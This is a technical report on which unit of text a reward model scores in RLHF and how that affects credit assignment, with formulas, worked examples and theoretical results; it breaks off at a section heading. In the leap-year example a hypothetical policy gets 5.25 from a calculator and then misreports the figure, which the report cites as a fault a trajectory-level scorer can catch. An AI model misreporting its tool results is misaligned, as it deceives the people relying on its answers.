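# Sequence-level reward modelling for language models, compared with token-level and response-level scoring

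## The units a reward model can score

A reward model is a neural network that reads text and returns a score, which estimates how much people would like the text or how likely it is to be correct. Developers train language models to earn high scores, or use the scores to pick the best of several finished answers. Each score applies to a unit of text, which can be a fragment of a word, a sentence, a complete answer, or the entire record of an AI agent's work on a task. Sequence-level reward modelling is a loose term for methods that score a run of text as one unit rather than scoring each word fragment separately.

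A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until it produces a special end-of-sequence token. The prompt together with the text written so far is the prefix. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a language model is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. Here, "policy" always means the language model in training, and "response" means the complete text it writes after one prompt.

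Language models first learn by imitating text one token at a time, both in pretraining on web text and in instruction tuning on sample answers to questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead adjusts the model at the level of the response, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). RLHF also shows the model which of two responses is better, and so what to avoid, while imitation only provides text to copy.

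### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF has two stages, which normally follow instruction tuning. In the first, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. In the second, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm updates the policy to produce higher-scoring text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Human evaluators picked the better of two summaries, and the reward model learned to predict the log odds that they would prefer a given summary.

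The best-known version is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank model outputs. They used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation round, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores outputs in place of the contractors, so the policy learns about their preferences only through those scores.

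Those numbers are a proxy, and a policy that chases them without restraint can drift into odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β sets the price of moving.

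In code, the drift penalty is usually computed for each token, as β times the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for that token to π₀'s. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.25, the log ratio is 0.69, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.035. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used that value of β in its experiments, and lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. The standard set-up therefore already mixes units. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which documents a widely used training framework, has a single reward for the prompt and response, given at the end of the episode, and a drift penalty at every token.

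### The standard reward model and its loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take the instruction-tuned language model and remove its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They replace it with a scalar head, a small linear layer that outputs a single number. The model processes the prompt and response together, and the head computes its output from the internal state at the last token. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its state at any token reflects only that token and those before it, and the last token's state is the only one that reflects the whole response.

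The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, a response that a person preferred, and a response that the person rejected. Nobody supplies an absolute score. The link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

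P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the preference probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down, and the push is stronger when the model assigns more probability to the wrong outcome.

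This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also has no term for individual parts of a response. If the person rejected an answer because of one false sentence, nothing in the loss identifies that sentence.

Variants of the loss keep the same unit. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch, because shuffling such closely related comparisons through the dataset made the model overfit. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss, so that strong preferences required a wider gap in scores than slight ones. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after the gains shrank at larger scale.

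Generative reward models write a judgement in words instead of using a scalar head, and a program extracts the score from the text. Some use a rubric, a list of criteria for the given prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a formulation in which a judge scores the response on each criterion and a weighted sum combines the scores. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on clarity, a response that scores 1 on correctness and 0.5 on clarity gets 0.8. Although the judge scores several criteria, the policy still receives one number per response.

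### Outcome models, process models and value functions

Research on mathematical reasoning introduced a further distinction between outcome reward models, which score a finished attempt as a whole, and process reward models, which score each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) defines an outcome model as a function of the problem and the complete solution, and a process model as a function of the problem, the earlier steps and the current step. The definition of an outcome model doesn't depend on the kind of label it learns from, which can be right-or-wrong labels, preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, or numerical ratings.

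Lambert uses "outcome reward model" more narrowly, for a network that predicts at every token whether the response will end in a correct answer. The design goes back to a 2021 paper on grade-school mathematics, which used the final verdict on each solution as the training target for every token in it. He would not apply the term to a Bradley-Terry model, even one trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions. He concedes that the literature uses the term in several ways, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone whether a network returns one score for the whole response or one for each token. From here on, this report uses the broad definition because it is more convenient for comparing units.

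A value function is easy to confuse with a token-level reward model because it also returns a number at every token. That number is a prediction of the reward still to come if the current policy continues from that prefix. The value function's targets change as the policy changes, whereas a reward model normally learns from a fixed set of labels. Value functions are used mainly inside the training algorithm.

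### How a score changes the policy

Most algorithms in use are policy-gradient methods. For each token the policy chose, they compute the change to the network that would make that token more likely, then multiply it by an advantage, which measures how much better the choice turned out than some baseline. The token becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

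Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the reward. In the simplest case, if the predicted reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a token, that token gets an advantage of 0.2. PPO therefore turns a single reward at the end of a response into a separate advantage for each token, and the quality of those advantages depends on the value function. PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction from what it was when the response was generated, that token no longer contributes to the policy update.

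Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses score 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The average is 0.6, so before any division the first response has an advantage of 0.6 and the last has −0.6. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if some phrases are better than others.

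Best-of-N selection involves no training. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score, which in this example is 1.2. Only the ranking matters, so the scale of the scores does not affect which response is selected.

### Four choices that papers often run together

A phrase such as "token-level reward" can refer to at least four decisions about a training system. These decisions can be made separately, and much confusion comes from assuming that one settles the others.

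A reward model's input may be the prompt and the complete response, only a prefix, or a log that includes tool outputs. It may also include a reference answer. The text being scored can be only part of this input. For example, a model can process a conversation of twenty messages and score only the last reply.

Labels also differ in what they cover. A labeller may have compared two complete responses, marked a single reasoning step, or highlighted a phrase. Sometimes the label comes from a program that checks the final answer, with no person involved.

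The unit a reward model scores can differ from the unit its labels cover. The token-by-token outcome model described above returns a score at every token, although each label covers a whole solution. Calling it "token-level" describes only its outputs.

The last unit is the one that the policy update treats as a single action. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes a response as an episode and each token in it as an action. Lambert's comparison of RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning treats the complete response as the action, which makes this a bandit problem, with one decision and one reward. Both describe the same kind of training. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so if every token receives the same undiscounted reward, the basic policy gradient is the same under either description. The descriptions stop being equivalent once the algorithm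 adds something that works token by token, such as PPO's value function or its clipping. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO, instead computes one probability ratio for the entire response. The "sequence" in its name refers to the update, not the reward model.

| Design | What the model reads | What the label covers | What gets a score | What counts as an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
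| Bradley-Terry reward model with PPO | Prompt and complete response | A pair of complete responses | The response | A token, with its own advantage |
| Bradley-Terry reward model with GRPO | Prompt and complete response | A pair of complete responses | The response | A token, with an advantage shared across the response |
| Outcome model with a prediction at every token, used for best-of-N | Each prefix in turn | The final answer | Each token, then combined for the response | None, since the policy does not change |
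| Process reward model with PPO | Prompt and steps so far | A reasoning step | The step | A token |

The last choice is easier to see in work on agents, which act over many turns with tools. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys methods of credit assignment, which are ways to work out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward. The survey treats each token as an action in single-response reasoning, and the model's whole message at each turn as an action in agent training. An experiment in *ProCredit* (2026) used a measure of an agent's progress through its task as the reward signal, kept that signal fixed, and changed only the unit that received credit. Credit per turn beat credit per token by 8.3 points on a task-completion measure for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 points at 9 billion, while the two were level at 35 billion. The token version added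 no information because it spread each turn's reward evenly across the turn's tokens, which shows that using a smaller unit does not by itself make the signal more detailed.

An update can also combine units. In one household task in *VETTA* (2026), an agent had to look at a book under a lamp. Each of three turns received its own advantage, and each word then received a small correction. The final turn had an advantage of 1.875, and the word "desklamp" in that turn received a correction of 0.421, for a total of 2.296.

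### One answer under five kinds of scoring

Take the question "Is 2100 a leap year?" and this reply:

> A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it exactly. Dividing 2100 by 400 gives exactly 5. So 2100 is not a leap year.

The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong because the result is 5.25. The conclusion is right but contradicts the sentence before it. The scores below are invented to show how the kinds of scoring differ.

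Final-answer scoring assigns a 1 because the verdict, "not a leap year", is correct. The faulty arithmetic does not affect the score. A program can do this scoring without a learned model, as is common in mathematics and coding.

Response-level scoring gives all three sentences together a single score, perhaps 0.3, that balances the correct conclusion against the error in reaching it. Final-answer scoring also produces one number, but a response-level model takes the arithmetic as input and can lower the score for the error. The single score doesn't show where the error is.

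Segment-level scoring gives each sentence its own score, say 0.9, −0.8 and 0.5 for a three-sentence response. If the training algorithm or best-of-N needs one number for the response, an aggregation function has to combine the three. The sum is 0.6, the mean is 0.2 and the minimum is −0.8, so the same response can rate as decent or terrible depending on the function. Unlike the mean, the sum also favours or penalises longer responses.

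Token-level scoring assigns a score to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Most tokens might score near zero, while "exactly" and "5" in the second sentence get strongly negative scores. It is less clear what a score for "a" or "by" should mean, and a person would struggle to label them.

Now suppose the policy had a calculator. Before replying, it wrote some private reasoning, sent "2100 / 400" to the tool and received 5.25. Trajectory-level scoring gives one number to this whole record, including the tool call, its output and the reply. Unlike a response-level model, which receives only the reply, a trajectory-level model can detect that the policy had the right figure and misreported it, which is a worse fault than a slip in mental arithmetic.

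Segments are the least standardised of these units. A segment may be a phrase, a sentence, a paragraph or a step of reasoning. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses "thoughts", whose boundaries the language model marks as it writes. The paper also lists other conventions: steps marked by a person or a judging model, blocks of a fixed number of tokens, and cuts based on token counts or on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Liu and colleagues add methods that merge neighbouring steps or split the text according to the model's confidence. Two papers can therefore both report "step-level" results for segments of very different lengths.

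The larger units also differ in length. By Zhang's figures, a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics competition. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per task. A single score for a trajectory can therefore cover more than two hundred times as much text as a single score for a response.

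### What "sequence-level" means

Most papers use "sequence-level" for what this report calls response-level. Lambert describes the ordinary reward model as giving a sequence-level quality score. *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for machine translation, uses "sequence-level reward modelling" for giving a single score to the complete response, and equates it with outcome reward modelling. *DTCA* (2026) uses "sequence-level rewards" in much the same sense. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast with token-level scoring but uses the clearer term "response-level".

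Other papers use "sequence" differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), the "full sequence" that shares one advantage is a whole multi-turn trajectory, including its searches and intermediate decisions. Elsewhere, "sequence" can mean a segment, which is a short run of tokens inside a response. Related terms also vary. *ForkGRPO* (2026) uses both "trajectory-level" and "response-level" for the same advantage. The two terms are equivalent there because a response without tools or further turns is the entire trajectory. They are not equivalent in *VETTA*, where "response-level credit" applies to one turn and a trajectory contains several.

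From here on, this report uses "sequence-level" only as the general term for methods that score a run of tokens as a unit. "Segment-level" methods score each run of several tokens within a response. "Response-level" methods give one score to a complete response to one prompt, and "trajectory-level" methods give one score to a whole record of reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and replies. If a paper labels its method differently, this report uses the term that matches the unit the method scores.

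## Whether one score per response is enough

The usual argument for finer scores is based on credit assignment, since a single score for a whole response does not show which parts earned it. Scores for many responses together do carry information about the parts, and the dispute is about how many responses it takes to extract it. Estimates range from a modest multiple to an exponential number, depending on assumptions about the task.

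### One reward for every token

For a prompt x and a response y, *ARCA* (2026), a paper on credit assignment without a value function, gives the basic policy-gradient update as

g = (R(x, y) − b(x)) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token, ∇ log π is the change to the network's parameters that would make that token more likely, R is the response-level reward, and b is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. The reward is outside the sum, so all the tokens share it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO has the same property when the only reward comes at the end. If a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, the preamble and filler are reinforced as much as that step.

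Suppose a response has three segments of quality +1, +1 and −1, the reward is their sum, and the baseline is zero. The reward is +1, so the update makes all three segments more likely, including the bad one. With qualities of −1, −1 and +1, the update would make the good segment less likely. *R³L* (2026), which trains agents, describes the same problem over many turns, where a failure at the last step suppresses the correct reasoning before it.

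A single response is a misleading test, though, because training averages over many. Suppose each of a response's three segments is equally likely to be good (+1) or bad (−1), independently of the others. A bad third segment then appears in four equally likely responses, with totals of +1, −1, −1 and −3. Only the response with a total of +1 reinforces the bad segment. The average is −1, which is the segment's own quality, so in expectation the shared reward pushes in the right direction and by the right amount, although sharing adds noise.

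### How the noise grows with length

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the shared advantage into a token's own contribution and the sum of all the other contributions, which acts as noise in that token's update. The same split works for segments. Suppose a response has T segments, each segment's reward has a variance of 1, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is

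Var(R) = T + T(T − 1)ρ

If a response has 20 segments whose rewards each have a variance of 1, the variance of the total is 20 when the rewards are independent, 58 when each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, and 20², or 400, when they are fully correlated. Averaging over n responses divides the variance by n, so in the independent case, estimating one segment's credit from the total takes about 20 times as many responses as estimating it from the segment's own reward.

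The figure of 400 does not measure lost information, although the T² growth can make training unstable if nothing rescales the rewards. When all the segments' rewards rise and fall together, the total is 20 times any one of them, so dividing by 20 recovers each segment's reward exactly. GRPO removes this scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. When the segments' rewards are independent, one segment's reward is harder to recover because its correlation with the total is only 1/√20, or 0.22.

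### Earlier segments, later segments and the whole

The rewards of the other segments are not all noise. It depends on whether they come before or after the segment in question.

The current segment cannot affect the rewards of earlier segments, because the policy wrote those first. A developer can leave the earlier rewards out if each segment has its own, but needs a better baseline if the response has only a single score. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's possible choices is Σ π ∇ log π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0. PPO's value function can subtract what the earlier segments contributed because it depends on the prefix, whereas GRPO's group average cannot because it depends only on the prompt. *R³L* gets a similar effect by retrying a task from a chosen turn and leaving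 everything before that turn, which both attempts share, out of the update.

A value function introduces its own errors. PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, and without discounting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted at its prefix. At λ = 0, it is the change in predicted value from one token to the next. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) explains that a high λ relies on observed rewards, which are unbiased but noisy, while a low λ reduces the noise but makes the advantages more sensitive to the value function's errors. Those errors can be large. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites experiments in which value networks trained on final outcomes converged to nearly the same prediction for all early steps.

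The current segment may affect the rewards of later segments. Suppose an explanation can open with careful definitions, which score 0 but allow the next two paragraphs to score +1 each, or with a lively anecdote, which scores +0.5 but leaves both later paragraphs at 0. The definitions lead to a total of 2, compared with 0.5 for the anecdote, yet an update that credits each segment only with its own reward favours the anecdote. Dropping later rewards reduces the noise, but the update then ignores how a segment affects what follows.

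This changes the variance comparison. If each of 20 independent segments is credited with its own reward and all later ones, the first segment's total includes 20 rewards and the last segment's only one. The average variance is 10.5, about half that of a single total. Separate rewards achieve the full twentyfold reduction only if the developer also assumes that later text doesn't depend on the current segment. That assumption is reasonable for a list of unrelated tips but not for a proof. A perfect value function would also reduce the variance to 10.5, using one response-level score, but the algorithm would have to learn that function first. Separate rewards avoid this step, which makes them attractive in practice. Whether ignoring later effects hurts training more than the lower noise helps has to be tested in experiments, such as those that train with paragraph-level rewards.

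Some qualities of a response don't belong to any single segment. If one paragraph puts a meeting on Tuesday and another puts it on Thursday, each can look fine alone. A missing safety warning is not in any segment. Emadi makes a similar point about proofs, where a step that looks irregular may be valid in context. Emadi also warns that a reward based on the sum of correct steps would give nearly full marks to an invalid proof. If each of 100 steps is correct 99% of the time, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

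A scorer that reads the whole prefix can partly fix this. It can penalize the sentence that introduced the contradiction, and penalize the end-of-sequence token for the missing warning. But a penalty on that last token does not show where the warning should have gone.

### Learning step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from each sequence's total reward needs no more data than learning from per-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. The horizon is the number of steps, which may be tokens, segments or an agent's turns. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a and earns a reward r(s, a). The dataset contains n complete sequences from an older policy, with the states, actions and total reward of each, but not the rewards of the individual steps.

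Their method is simple. Take a set of candidate step-reward functions and pick the one whose totals best fit the recorded totals, by least squares. Then use it to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of data, and run any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(M/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average total, Ĵ(π) is its average under the fitted function, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The theorem assumes that totals lie between 0 and 1, that each total is the sum of its step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

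C(π) measures how well the old data cover the new policy, π. For each state and action, we divide the probability that π reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability under the old policy. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy relies on an action that never occurs in the data, C(π) is infinite and the guarantee is meaningless.

This is a much weaker requirement than covering complete sequences. For example, a task might have 20 steps, with a choice of two actions at each, and a state that records only the step number. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes action 1. At each step the new policy takes action 1 twice as often as the old one, so C(π) is 2. The old policy produces the complete sequence of twenty 1s with probability 1/2²⁰, so the equivalent ratio for complete sequences is about a million. Before this result, the standard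 way to bound the error for a new policy used the ratio for complete sequences.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted function might overrate an opening by 0.3, underrate the ending that followed it by 0.3, and match the total. It would then give the wrong total when a new policy joins this opening to a different ending. Suppose there are two routes to a station, A1 and A2, and two routes onward, B1 and B2, and the data include the totals for all four journeys. Comparing A1+B1 with A2+B1 gives the difference between A1 and A2, and comparing A1+B1 with A1+B2 gives the difference between B1 and B2. One could still add a constant to both A routes and subtract it from both B routes, but this would not change any total.

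Jia and colleagues generalise this with the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the process reached it. Given the state, the past and the future vary independently, so future errors cannot consistently cancel past errors that fluctuate. If the errors on totals are small, the error accumulated before any commonly visited state must therefore be nearly constant, and the error after it must be nearly the opposite constant. States where this fails are rare in the old data, and the new policy visits them at most C(π) times as often. Along a sequence that avoids them, the constants cancel from one step to the next, and the remaining error grows only in proportion to H.

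### When the state is the whole prefix

In text generation, routes A1 and A2 never lead to the same station. The state is the prefix, so two different openings put the policy in different states for the rest of the response. At the last step, the prefix and the final token together identify one complete response, and the coverage ratio there is the ratio for that response. State-action coverage can never exceed coverage of complete sequences, so for a given prompt the two are equal:

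C(π) = max over y of π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes compound. If the new policy makes every token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is about 145. At 5%, it is about 39 billion. The number of sequences needed for a given accuracy is proportional to this ratio. The KL drift penalty helps, but it limits the average logarithm of the ratio, while C(π) depends on the response with the largest ratio.

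Jia and colleagues acknowledge this reduction when they discuss direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The theorem still holds for text. Nor does the reduction show that per-token rewards would be better, because the standard guarantees for step rewards use the same coverage term and weaken as it grows. But the theorem was attractive mainly because it replaced the enormous ratio for complete sequences with a much smaller one, and when the state is a prefix, there is no smaller ratio to use.

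The solution is to assume more structure. Emadi treats "Therefore x = 5" and a longer wording of the same conclusion as one abstract state, because they express the same mathematical content. Responses that open differently can then reach the same state. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, mention another relaxation, which measures coverage only through the functions that the learner might fit. Neural reward models presumably benefit from something of this kind, since they generalise across wordings, but neither paper measures how much.

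Under the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem also extends to preferences between complete sequences. The error bound then gains a factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the range of possible totals. The exponential part is about 7 when V = 1 and about 22,000 when V = 5. It grows this quickly because people choose a far better response almost every time, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

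### What a total costs, and when it fails

The factors ignored by "up to polynomial factors" can be large. Ren and Xie give more precise rates for the same kind of fixed dataset, with step rewards between 0 and 1. To get within ε of the best policy, their algorithm needs on the order of C·H⁴/ε² sequences labelled with total rewards, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The corresponding lower bound for per-step rewards is H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of H, or 20 for a 20-step task. Their hard case is a deterministic chain with one state per step and two actions, so the extra factor comes from compressing H rewards into one number rather than from poor coverage or unpredictable transitions.

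Learning from one score per response can require far more data if the total is a product of the step scores instead of a sum. Suppose a task succeeds only when every step is right, with two actions per step and random choices in the data. With 20 steps, about one sequence in a million succeeds, and the rest all score zero. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need on the order of 2^H sequences for a task with H steps, even though each correct action appears in half of the data and C is at most 2. With a label on every step, a handful of sequences would be enough to identify the correct actions.

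Final-answer scoring in mathematics resembles this, since one wrong step can spoil the answer. But a pretrained policy chooses its steps better than chance. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts, and the successes and failures are easy to compare. The exponential result is therefore most relevant to problems that the policy almost never solves.

Emadi reaches an exponential result with a different argument. He assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so that at most a fraction η of the statistical signal survives. The number of outcomes needed to judge a step then grows by a factor of 1/η for every step between it and the end. In his example with η = 0.9, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Sampling more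 responses to the same prompt helps only to a limited extent, because if their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, any number of them provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent outcomes.

Emadi notes that his setting lies outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the coverage term grows exponentially with the horizon. In his model, the signal that fades is the difference a step makes to the success rate, which is roughly a tenth of a percentage point at the 110-step limit in his example. Steps that can't be judged from outcomes therefore hardly affect outcomes, at least under the current policy, which makes his bound less alarming than it first appears. The lost signal matters more to someone who wants the reasoning itself to be valid, or who expects later steps to become more sensitive to earlier ones as the policy improves.

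*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some theory on how outcome rewards can teach a model about steps. It analyses a model that writes out a thought and then predicts whether a piece of reasoning succeeded, with a reward that depends only on the prediction. The paper proves a lower bound on how much the thought must reveal about which steps were correct. The bound is strong if the prediction is not trivial, the model usually gets it right, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The all-or-nothing task above meets the last two conditions but not the first. Almost every attempt fails, so a model that always predicts failure will nearly always be right without examining any steps.

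### Advantages work as step rewards, Q-values may not

A developer who has only final outcomes can still derive step rewards from them. The usual method is to stop after a step, have a reference policy μ finish the response many times, and average the final rewards. This average estimates the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then following μ. Subtracting V(s), the expected reward from following μ from state s onward, gives the advantage, A(s, a).

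Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ are valid step rewards: the policy that maximises their sum also maximises the original reward. For text the argument takes two lines. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the advantage at step h is

A(s_h, a_h) = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h)

When these are added up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(s₁). V(s₁) depends only on the prompt, so it cannot change which response is best.

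Q-values have no such guarantee, and the paper gives a small counterexample, retold here as a writing task. A response opens with plan B or plan C, and the opening itself gets no reward. After plan B, a good ending gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets 0. After plan C, a good ending gets 2/3 and a bad one gets 1/2. The reference policy μ opens with plan B and always writes the bad ending. The table shows the total reward for each plan when the new policy writes the good ending.

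| Response | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B, good ending | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Plan C, good ending | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q-values as rewards, plan C scores highest, and the policy gets a third less reward than it could have. The Q-value of opening with plan C already includes the 1/2 that μ would get from the ending, and the ending then adds its own reward. Advantages avoid this double counting because each one subtracts the reward μ was already expected to get.

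Jia and colleagues conclude that the widespread use of Q-values as rewards is theoretically incorrect. Their counterexample proves that the practice can fail, but not that it usually does, and it concerns rewards whose sum a policy is trained to maximise. Q-values and advantages give the same ranking when a developer uses them to choose between next steps from the same prefix, because V(s) is the same for every step. The paper's positive result about advantages guarantees the right optimum for any μ, but not that a policy will learn equally fast with every μ, and estimating advantages takes many extra samples.

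### The gap in online learning

All the results on fixed datasets leave out exploration. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies the online setting, which is closer to RLHF, where the policy generates its own responses during training. The paper's first algorithm learns from total rewards with on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² sequences, leaving aside the complexity of the candidate functions. C_cov, the coverability, measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. The number of sequences required is within a factor of about H of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

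The algorithm fits the reward function and the value function jointly, and Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first can leave the learner choosing the worse action. In their example, the true rewards are 0.20 for the first step and then 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. An incorrect candidate assigns 0 to the first step and then 0.38 to action 1 or 0.39 to action 2. Both sets of rewards give a total of 0.39 for action 2. A learner that adopts the incorrect candidate will keep choosing action 2, so it never observes the total for action 1 that would reveal the error. The loss is only 0.01, but more data of the same kind would not remove it.

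Their negative result is an exponential gap between step rewards and totals, in a problem with only two steps. The learner first picks a vector a of length 1 from a large set, in which one member, v, is the hidden target. The alignment ⟨a, v⟩ is 1 if the learner has picked v and at most 2/3 otherwise. The state at the second step is simply a. On average, the rewards are

step 1: [max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − 2/3) + ⟨a, v⟩ + 1] / 3

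step 2: [1 − ⟨a, v⟩] / 3

| Alignment with the target | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With step rewards, the second reward falls steadily as the guess gets closer, so the learner can work out the target in a number of trials that grows with d², where d is the number of dimensions. When the rewards are summed, the alignment terms cancel and every wrong guess earns the same 0.667. The learner can then do little better than try the vectors one by one, so the number of trials grows exponentially with d, as the number of vectors does.

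Text generation has the same kind of transitions as this example. Appending a token is deterministic and known in advance, and the new state contains the token just chosen, as the second state here contains a. Determinism therefore does not prevent the gap. Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm for deterministic processes, with a polynomial bound, but that bound also depends on coverability. If any policy is allowed, coverability for a single prompt is as large as the number of possible responses, because a dataset would have to cover each of them.

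The exponential gap requires step rewards that are informative separately but cancel in the total, and someone who can observe them. If a person prefers one complete answer to another, there may be no hidden step rewards to recover. A pretrained policy also starts with a strong bias towards sensible responses, whereas the learner in the example has no information about which vector to try first. Text generation belongs to the class of processes in which the gap can occur, but nobody has proved that ordinary preference or correctness rewards produce it.

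## Scoring unfinished text with a model trained on complete responses

A response-level reward model can score any text, including half an answer, but ordinary training data contain only complete responses, so nothing in its training makes the score for half an answer predict the quality of the finished one. If the score did predict this, developers could score tokens and segments without collecting new labels. They could then abandon weak drafts early, choose the best of several next sentences, or reward a policy segment by segment.

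Most research on this problem concerns reward-guided decoding, in which a developer leaves the language model frozen and uses a reward model to adjust its choices as it writes. ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, does this at every token with an ordinary response-level model. For a prefix p and a candidate next token v, the adjusted probability is

π(v | p) ∝ π₀(v | p) · e^(w · r(p + v))

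where π₀ is the frozen language model, r is the reward model, w sets the strength of the guidance and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the candidates are "Yes", with probability 0.6, and "It", with probability 0.4, and the prefixes they would create score 0.2 and 1.0. With w = 1.5, the probabilities become 31% and 69%. Adding the same constant to both scores would change nothing, so guidance depends entirely on differences between the prefix scores.

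### Why the loss leaves prefix scores open

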